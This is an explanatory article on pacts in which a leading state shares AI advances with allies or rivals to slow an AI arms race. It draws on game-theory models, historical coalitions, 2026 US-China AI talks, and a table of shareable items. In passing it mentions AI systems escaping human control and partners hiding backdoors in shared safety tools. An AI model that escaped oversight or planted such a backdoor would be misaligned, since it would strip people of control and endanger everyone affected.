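# Alliances that share AI advances to slow an arms race

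## What is the idea of sharing AI advances within an alliance?

Sharing AI advances within an alliance is a proposed way to slow an AI race, in which states develop artificial intelligence faster and less safely because they fear another state will get ahead. In a sharing pact, the state in front (the leader) shares some of what it has built or discovered, and the states behind it (the followers) accept limits or duties in return, above all a promise to stay out of the most dangerous work. The case for such a pact rests on catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI will cause very large harm across borders, whether because people lose control of a system, misuse it or fight a war with it. Such a catastrophe would hurt the winner of the race as well as the losers, so both have something to gain from a more careful contest.

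The leader may share a new model, a training method, a safety method or a discovery that researchers made with AI. Each of these counts as an AI advance if others do not yet have it.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes data, methods and compute (chips and computing time), and produces a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process these examples for weeks or months. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the model.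 In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good answers.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

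Methods are the know-how that turns data and chips into a good model, and they improve fast. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls around sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 60,000 chips one year would need about 10,000 for the same time the next. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic, credits better algorithms with a large part of models' recent gains in capability. A leader that shares its methods therefore gives followers much of what they need to build their own frontier models.

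Copying a finished model costs almost nothing by comparison. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. According to the software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the download was 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Seven companies were already selling access to the model through one online marketplace. Anyone with a copy still needs chips to run it, so a state with few chips can run few copies.

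A leader can also keep the weights and grant access, which means letting others use the model over the internet while it runs on the leader's computers. The leader can withdraw access at any time. Others can still copy some of the model's ability through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps followers catch up, but it does not advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to imitate.

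### Why states hurry

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself alarm another, which responds in kind. Both can end up less safe even though neither wanted a fight. The "missile gap" of the 1950s shows that such fears can have little basis. US experts believed that the Soviet Union had stockpiled intercontinental missiles, and they led a sprint to build an American stockpile. According to Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, a 1961 intelligence estimate revealed that the Soviets had four missiles when the sprint began.

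AI makes this kind of misjudgment easier. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different views of who is ahead. The potential gains also look enormous. Transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the balance of power between states, might arrive suddenly if AI systems begin to improve their successors, and a state that expects this has reason to treat every month as decisive. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire human-level AI first.

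Safety work takes time and staff, so a hurried developer is tempted to cut it back. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, Miles Brundage warns that the speed of development is already leading developers to cut corners. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees the main danger as the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI arrives, when states may miscalculate. If Kreps is right, slowing the race has the drawback of prolonging that period.

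The word "race" is disputed. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But a security dilemma can arise even if China isn't racing, because American fear of a Chinese race is enough to make the US start racing, and the Chinese government can observe that.

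### How sharing could slow a race

Sharing could remove the fear of being left behind. If the leader passes on its best model, the follower catches up at once and neither gains a decisive military edge. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) therefore propose a laboratory that would merge, for example, the American company OpenAI with the Chinese company DeepSeek and give both governments versions of the same model. They chose a joint laboratory because, under a simple promise to swap models, a state could develop a better model in secret and send its rival the inferior one. Clare, Manning and Dennis make a weaker version of this argument in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggesting that a state will see less to lose in coming second if it can count on a share of the benefits.

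A leader in AI can also share advances in exchange for a follower's restraint. The standard example of such a bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, applies this bargain to AI and analyzes it with a formal model. The follower gives up pursuing transformative AI, and the leader keeps supplying the follower with less advanced discoveries.

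This exchange fits poorly with the first argument. Goldstein and Salib want to close the gap between the two states so that neither has to fear the other. Stafford and Trager let the leader keep its lead and win the race, so the follower must value the stream of shared technology enough to accept that outcome. A pact that shares only older discoveries may persuade the follower to hold back without doing much to reduce its fear of what happens once the leader wins.

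Sharing can also reduce accidents. The first use of an untested design can cause an accident that harms everyone, and two states that race will each run their own first trials, often of the same design. If only the leader experiments and then shares what has worked, there are no duplicate trials, which halves the expected number of accidents when the two states' research is equally risky. The leader can also share tested safety methods without sharing the capable model. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have hit American cities, so better Soviet locks protected Americans too. Sharing only safety methods requires the leader to give up less than the other forms of sharing do, provided that the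 methods reveal little about how to build a stronger system.

### Pauses, limits, export controls and open release

A pause stops AI development without any sharing of advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats it as the extreme case of "pacing", which means slowing AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can keep up. The heads of several leading US companies endorsed pacing in September 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), discusses a version from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would commit not to cross certain capability limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This kind of pacing restrains the leader, whereas a sharing pact can let the leader continue while the followers hold back. A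 leader that pauses alone also loses some of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) measures that lead as "catch-up time", the number of months the leader could stop, starting now, and still be ahead.

Arms-control agreements cap or ban the weapons each side holds. New START, for example, limited the nuclear launchers of the United States and Russia. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop further advances towards superintelligence, with arrangements for each to check on the other. Goldstein and Salib doubt that states would accept AI disarmament, because a government that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines, science and wealth it expects from it, whereas one that scraps missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. Sharing AI advances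 appeals to people who accept this objection but still think the race is too dangerous.

Export controls withhold technology, but a pact to share AI may use them to enforce its terms, because the threat of being denied access gives states a reason to make concessions. Without an offer of access, the controls encourage states to build their own AI instead. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states now have a strategic reason to build their own AI.

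Open release, by contrast, shares an AI advance with allies and rivals alike. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, governments could download them without promising restraint, although the licence placed conditions on some large commercial users.

### Allies and rivals

There are two kinds of proposals for sharing AI advances, which writers often confuse. In sharing among allies, the leading state passes its advances to friendly states, as the United States might to Britain or Japan. In sharing between rivals, it passes them to the state it is racing against, which today would mean an exchange between the United States and China.

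In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues in detail for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train frontier models together. Allies would share a cost that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and they would contribute what the United States lacks, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chip factories. The partnership would then have a clear lead, and therefore time to test its systems properly. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz summarises, also relies on a club whose members regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits broadly and restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-member states.

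Sharing advances within an alliance does not remove the outside rival's reason to race, since China would face a richer and better-equipped opponent. Belfield argues that a joint project would still frighten China less than a purely American one, because Washington would struggle to prepare a surprise attack in secret while dozens of foreign officials and companies could see the work. But Belfield accepts that a rival with no hope of winning can only submit, negotiate or threaten, and the threats could range from cyberattacks to military strikes. A joint project can more directly keep the allies from starting a race of their own. Belfield considers that possibility, in the form of a European and East Asian project without the United States, and finds it a distant second best for them.

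Goldstein and Salib propose sharing between rivals, and Stafford and Trager's bargain, written with US-Chinese competition in mind, is also between rivals. Sharing of this kind addresses the race directly, but it requires the leader to strengthen the state it trusts least, and good relations among allies are little evidence that a leader would do that.

### Promises, checks and leaks

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will remain in the promiser's interest. Stafford and Trager argue that cash is a poor basis for one. A follower that receives a lump sum can keep the money and continue racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the follower can no longer catch up, and a follower that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

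Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Belfield's scheme relies on frontier training needing huge, visible data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers. A dangerous project is easier to hide if it needs less compute, and Belfield concedes that large gains in algorithms would weaken the scheme. McCandlish's remarks, as 自由時報 reported them, suggest that such gains have arrived.

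Free-riding is enjoying a shared good while leaving others to provide it. A state that contributes no money and accepts no limits still benefits when other states' caution prevents a catastrophe, and an ally may take the leader's models while contributing less than its share of funding or security. Leakage is the spread of shared material to a state or group outside the pact. Belfield cites the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who worked on the Manhattan Project and spied for the Soviet Union. Several of the other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding foreigners would not have stopped the leaks.

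## Do governments treat catastrophic AI risk as a common threat?

A sharing pact between rivals depends on both governments fearing an AI catastrophe enough to cooperate with a state they distrust. Enemies have joined forces against a common danger before, as they did against Nazi Germany. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both described AI as a shared danger and agreed to talk about it, but they accepted no limits on developing it and kept competing.

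### When enemies become allies

The political scientist Stephen Walt developed balance-of-threat theory in the 1980s to explain how states choose their allies. He argued that states band together against whichever state seems most threatening. Earlier theorists had held that they do so against the strongest. In Walt's theory, how threatening a state seems depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War, although it was richer and stronger than the Soviet Union. Soviet armies were closer, and the Soviet government seemed more aggressive.

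Allies usually share an enemy already, so cooperation between rivals is the harder case. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven coalitions between rivals, including Athens and Sparta against Persia, and Venice and Spain against the Ottoman Empire. MIRI, a US non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, also argues that states will spend heavily to defeat a serious threat. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual economic output.

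One of the seven is the Second United Front, in which China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. In December 1936 two generals serving under the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, took him prisoner in Xi'an and pressed him to fight the Japanese instead of the Communists. After Japan's full-scale invasion in July 1937, Communist troops came under nominal Nationalist command. But each party kept its own army and territory and expected to fight the other after the war. In January 1941 Nationalist troops surrounded about 9,000 soldiers of the Communist New Fourth Army and killed or captured most of them. The two sides barely cooperated after that, and full civil war resumed in 1946.

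MIRI holds that coalitions last as long as the threat does, but the United Front between China's Nationalists and Communists largely collapsed while Japan still occupied much of the country, because both parties were already preparing to fight each other. A pact to share AI advances could fail in the same way if its members use those advances to prepare for a later contest with each other.

MIRI's list also leaves out coalitions that never formed. In the summer of 1939, Britain and France tried to form an alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany. The talks failed, and in August Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler.

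Ronald Reagan posed the best-known thought experiment on this subject during a walk at the 1985 Geneva summit, when he asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev later recalled answering that it would, and Reagan promised the same in return. Reagan repeated the idea at the United Nations in 1987, saying that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced a threat from another planet.

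### A danger that the partners create themselves

Unlike a threat from aliens, the threat from AI comes partly from the would-be partners' own projects, which makes cooperation harder in several ways.

Fighting Japan could strengthen both the Chinese Nationalists and the Communists, who gained weapons, recruits and territory, but a state that holds back on AI gives up power it expects to want. It is also easier to see whether an ally has sent troops to the front than whether it has stopped a research project. And each government can believe that only the other's project is dangerous, and therefore that the solution is to win the race.

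Walt's theory gives another reason for doubt. An AI system that might one day escape human control has no territory, and nobody can observe its intentions before it exists, whereas a rival government has armies, borders and a record of past behaviour. Better AI would also increase the rival's ability to attack, so officials who judge threats as Walt described may react to progress in AI by fearing the rival more.

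MIRI accepts that AI is not an external threat in the way a hostile state is, but suggests that people could come to see a data centre full of superhuman AI as a hostile foreign power. But the data centre would have an owner, who would expect to profit from it until something went wrong.

A closer parallel also comes from Geneva in 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The danger in that case came from their own arsenals, and they took two more years to sign a treaty that scrapped a class of missiles.

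### How much risk makes restraint worthwhile?

A simple example shows how the size of the danger affects whether states race. Two states each choose to race or refrain. If both refrain, each gets 4. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both race, each expects 0. Each state that races has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, which would give both states −100 instead of any other payoff.

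Suppose first that the other state refrains. Racing then yields 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*. This is more than the 4 from refraining when *p* is below 6/110, or about 5.5%.

If the other state races, refraining yields −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or −10 − 90*p*. If both race, they avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − *p*)², so each expects −100(1 − (1 − *p*)²), or −200*p* + 100*p*². Racing is better when *p* is below 10%.

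| Risk from each racer (*p*) | Refrain, other refrains | Race, other refrains | Refrain, other races | Race, other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 7.8 | −11.8 | −4.0 |
| 8% | 4 | 1.2 | −17.2 | −15.4 |
| 15% | 4 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −27.8 |

When the risk is below about 5.5%, racing is best for each state whatever the other does. Both states race, although both would do better if neither did. At a risk of 2%, each expects a payoff of −4 instead of 4.

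When the risk is between 5.5% and 10%, each state wants to do what the other does, so each will refrain only if it trusts the other to do the same. The trust required falls quickly as the risk grows. At a risk of 6%, a state should refrain only if it is at least 86% sure that the other will too. At 9%, it needs to be only about 19% sure.

Above 10%, refraining is best even if the other state races, because a second racer would add more danger than advantage.

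The payoffs are fictional, and different payoffs would change the thresholds. Each government acts on the risk it believes in, whether or not it is right. If one government believes the risk is 2% and the other believes it is 8%, the first will race, and the second will race too once it realises this. If the second believes the risk is 12%, it will not race, even though the first does. A shared danger therefore does little for cooperation until both governments believe in it.

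Sharing would make winning less attractive and losing less painful. In the example, if both states trust that whoever gets ahead will share enough to cut the lone racer's gain from 10 to 7 and the other's loss from 10 to 5, the two thresholds fall to about 2.8% and 5%. Governments that fear AI less could then still hold back. But this works only if a state expects that a rival that stopped holding back and raced ahead would still share.

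### A model with a leader and a follower

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern with a more detailed model. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. Each state either races or pauses to make development as safe as possible. If a racing state wins, there is a fixed 15% chance of catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). The model varies how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning.

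Roussel and colleagues model two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, an outcome the paper calls "Preemption". Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, a pause holds if each state expects the other to keep it ("Trust"). Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever it expects the other to do ("Safe Harmony"). Cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the kind of change a sharing pact aims for, lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

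The model also covers unequal states. A leader with a 90% chance of winning if both states behave alike will pause whatever the follower does once the cost of catastrophe reaches about 1, because it will probably win anyway. The follower keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.7, since a cautious leader gives it a rare chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". A leader that slows down out of fear may therefore have to offer the follower something to get it to slow down too.

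The word "moratorium" in the paper's subtitle overstates what the model shows. In the model, a state that pauses can still win because pausing only slows it down. The results therefore support careful development more than they support a ban on building superintelligence.

The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, and governments may believe something quite different. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters from scientists, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. Little of this evidence concerns the Chinese leadership.

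Progress in AI may also make governments both more and less willing to pause. In the model, doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Impressive new systems probably frighten governments, but they also reduce that doubt, which encourages racing.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

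*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, provides some earlier evidence about how people behave in an AI race. It draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. The teams choose policies and research investments each turn, and facilitators work out the consequences. The facilitators found that races made the simulated world less stable and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. These findings are facilitators' observations, not the results of a controlled experiment, and players give up nothing real when they cooperate in a game.

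Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former US officials told Chow that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can therefore want talks for reasons that have little to do with a common threat.

A near miss that spring involved a danger that both governments could recognise. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst realised the assessment was baseless. Neither government has publicly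 linked the incident to the talks.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Chinese officials continued to say "AI".

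The agreement contained no limits on training or releasing models and left the incident channel largely undefined. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagree over who decides that an incident is serious, and China is unwilling to let one side set the definition alone. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

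The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* records that when a journalist asked in October for a date, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to another department. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, which would be a modest form of sharing between rivals.

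Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent reported the most concrete result, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

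*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, includes a general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military decisions. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding resembles a narrower agreement of November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

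### Shared danger and rivalry in official statements

American officials have described AI as both a shared danger and a contest, sometimes in the same speech. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but warned in the same remarks against illusions about the two countries' differences. Ten days later, after praising the military understanding, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

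Trump has put more weight on winning. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins," as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Around the time of the Washington summit, he was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead as a result. In Shenzhen, he called for cooperation on superintelligence but opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

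Chinese officials speak more consistently of cooperation. In Washington, Xi said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, and in Shenzhen he asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks. The rivalry shows in Chinese officials' complaints about American policy. When a journalist asked on 16 November about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China therefore sees American cooperation with allies as a way of shutting it out, which is a problem for any pact that shares AI advances among allies to calm a race with China.

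A government can call AI a common danger without giving anything up, so decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what it believes. On the same day as Mao's remarks, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could still get, because China was trying to build its own. Neither government has given up any AI capability for the sake of the other's safety, and a US-China joint laboratory would require far more of them than a dialogue does.

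This conduct has two possible explanations. The governments may think a catastrophe is unlikely, as in the part of the example where racing is always best, in which case better evidence of danger might change their minds. Or they may take the danger seriously but expect the other side to race anyway, in which case they need ways to check on each other. Sarah Kreps, whom ABC News interviewed after the September summit, leaned towards a mixture of the two, in which both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing.

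Governments' agreements so far mostly concern accidents between them, such as a false alarm or a military operation started by a machine. A government can guard against those dangers without slowing its own AI development, but it would have to slow down to guard against its own project escaping control, which is the risk a sharing pact is supposed to reduce.

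## What can be shared, and what can be taken back?

A leader that wants a follower to hold back can offer many things, from a report on a failed system to the method behind its best model. First, it has to consider what happens if the pact collapses and the recipient becomes an opponent again. The leader can cut off some kinds of help at that point, but the recipient will keep others permanently.

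The table lists nine things a state could share, roughly from the least sensitive to the most.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient gains | Can the leader withdraw it? | How far it helps a military rival | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Warning of failures that its own systems might repeat | No, but it can stop sending new ones | Very little | Weak points in the leader's systems |
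| Safety methods | Safer models of its own | No | Little, unless the method also makes models more useful | How the leader's safeguards work, which helps anyone trying to get round them |
| Test results | Knowledge of what a model can do and where it fails | No | Little for most tests, more for tests of hacking or weapons skills | Which abilities the leader knows how to measure |
| Access for safety testing before release | An early, independent look at a new model | Yes, but testers remember what they saw | Some, since it learns early what the model can do | The leader's release plans, and the testers' own worries |
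| General access | Use of a model that it did not have to build | Yes, apart from saved outputs | A good deal, but the leader may see the work | The recipient's questions and documents |
| Money from AI | Funds for any purpose | Future payments only | As much as the things it buys | Almost nothing |
| Chips | The means to train and run its own models | Yes if it rents them out, hardly if it ships them | A great deal | The chip's design, if it ships them |
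| Weights | A permanent copy to run and alter in private | No | A great deal, if the rival has enough chips | The model's structure, and flaws that attackers can look for unobserved |
| Training methods | Cheaper or better models from then on | No | A great deal, and for years, if the rival has chips and data | Where the leader's research is heading |

The leader cannot take back an incident report, but a rival can do little harm with one. Weights and training methods are far more dangerous to share, and the leader cannot take them back either. Model access and rented chips are valuable, and the leader can cut them off, which gives it more leverage over a state that relies on them than over one that has learned to build the model itself. Giving money reveals almost nothing about the technology, but a rival can spend it on chips.

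### Safety knowledge between rivals

Rivals already share some safety information. Clare and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions to prevent collisions. AI safety knowledge can be more sensitive, because some of it also makes AI more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This technique makes models both safer and more capable.

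Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for four dangers in joint safety research:

- The research might make AI more capable everywhere.
- It might help the rival more than the leader, and so narrow the leader's advantage.
- It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weaknesses of a country's computer networks.
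- It might give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They apply these to four areas of research and judge verification and shared protocols to be easier for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as how much compute went into a training run. A tool that measures compute does not improve the model. Checking can still give away secrets, since an inspector in a data centre may notice which chips it uses and how guards protect it. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival could also build a hidden flaw into a jointly developed tool and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and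 paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for securing weights or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little, although governments may try to skew the rules in their own favour. Agreement can still be hard despite the low technical risk. The United States and China, for example, dispute what counts as a serious AI incident.

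Infrastructure, such as computing centres and research software, is harder for rivals to share because the same chips can run a safety experiment or train an AI weapon, and because a partner could tamper with the system. Some testing software carries less risk. For example, the British government's AI safety institute has published its testing platform, Inspect.

Evaluations measure what a model can do. Testing whether it can attack a power grid may require secret knowledge of the grid. Good testers also try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can make the model more capable in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A precise test of a dangerous skill also helps anyone trying to create that skill measure their progress.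 Tests for false or biased answers raise fewer of these problems.

Allies can go further, as the American and British safety institutes did in 2024 when they jointly tested OpenAI's model o1 before its release. Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to lead to an exchange of testing practice between the United States and China. That exchange would be fairly safe if it covered general procedures, but much less safe if it covered the details of hacking tests.

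Bucknall and colleagues base their conclusions on argument, not on measurements of how much past projects leaked, and they do not compare the benefits of the four areas. Verification may matter more to a sharing pact than their ranking of risks suggests, because a promise to hold back is of little use if nobody can check it.

### Resources, access and money

Safety knowledge alone may not persuade a follower to give up dangerous work. Writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, Clare and colleagues divide the larger offers into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. They focus mainly on poorer countries and warn that sharing with a competitor would be riskier and politically harder.

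Resources include chips, data, skilled people and information about training. They let a country build AI for its own languages and needs without depending on a foreign company. But they also help people who want to build something harmful, and leading states are reluctant to part with them. Clare and colleagues see another drawback in moving chips away from the leading developers, which could slow progress at the frontier and delay its benefits. Slower progress would be an advantage for a pact meant to slow a race.

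A leader can rent out chips over the internet instead of shipping them, which lets it increase, reduce or end the supply later. The cloud provider could also classify customers' computing jobs to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. Shipped chips would need controls built into the hardware, which engineers have not fully developed.

Access spares the recipient the cost of developing a model. It also brings customers to the companies that own the models. The owner can restrict how users modify the model and can enforce rules against misuse. The main drawback for the recipient is that it may come to rely on a foreign model for its public services, and the leading state can then threaten to cut off access unless the recipient changes some unrelated policy.

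Money is the most flexible of the three, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on anything else, but it is hard to get anyone to pay. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, then moved to drop the cap to attract investors. Governments have a poor record too. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. A country that receives only money also has no say in how AI develops.

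Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) extend the complaint about dependence to the whole idea of sharing. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, they argue that "sharing" tends to strengthen the states that already lead, and that the United States and China may use it to compete for influence, much as they use foreign aid. They compare it to medical research, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material to laboratories in richer ones but have usually missed out on the resulting products. A follower that remembers such cases may prefer chips or training methods, which it can keep, even if the leader would rather give access.

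One compromise is to share AI but leave out the abilities most useful in war. Clare and colleagues expect this to be difficult and to make the AI less valuable to the recipient. They see fewer risks in defensive uses, such as protecting computer networks or spotting the start of a pandemic.

### Weights without chips

A leader that hands over a model's weights gives up control of that copy, but how much the recipient can do with it depends on how much compute the recipient has. Kimi K3, for example, has 1.56 terabytes of weights, which must be loaded into the memory of AI chips to run the model. If each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, one copy needs at least six chips. A state with 600 such chips could run at most 100 copies, while a state with 600,000 could run up to 100,000.

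Each copy can serve many users at once, so 100 copies may be plenty for a ministry, but they would not be enough to automate a large share of a country's research. Compute also affects the quality of the answers, because many models do better at mathematics and other reasoning with more computing time per problem. Two states with identical weights could therefore get very different results.

Other resources depend on each other in the same way. Training instructions are of little use without chips and data, and chips are of little use without people who know how to use them. A leader could in principle share weights and methods fairly freely while tightly controlling chips. This protection weakens over time, since a state that receives weights today can buy or rent chips later, and engineers keep finding ways to run models with less computing power. It is weakest against China, which already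 has a lot of computing power.

### How access leaks capability

Access to a model is easier to withdraw than its weights, but a recipient can keep some of the model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers, sometimes on only a small number of them. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, a model trained on fewer than 920 examples from a stronger model reasoned notably better than it had before, and better than versions that had learned by trial and error alone. It used more logical connectives and considered problems from more than one angle.

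The examples probably taught the model to make better use of what it already knew, since so few cannot have added much new knowledge. Very small models often fail to benefit from a strong model's long chains of reasoning. Distillation is therefore most useful to a state that can already train good models, and a rival is more likely than a small ally to be able to do that.

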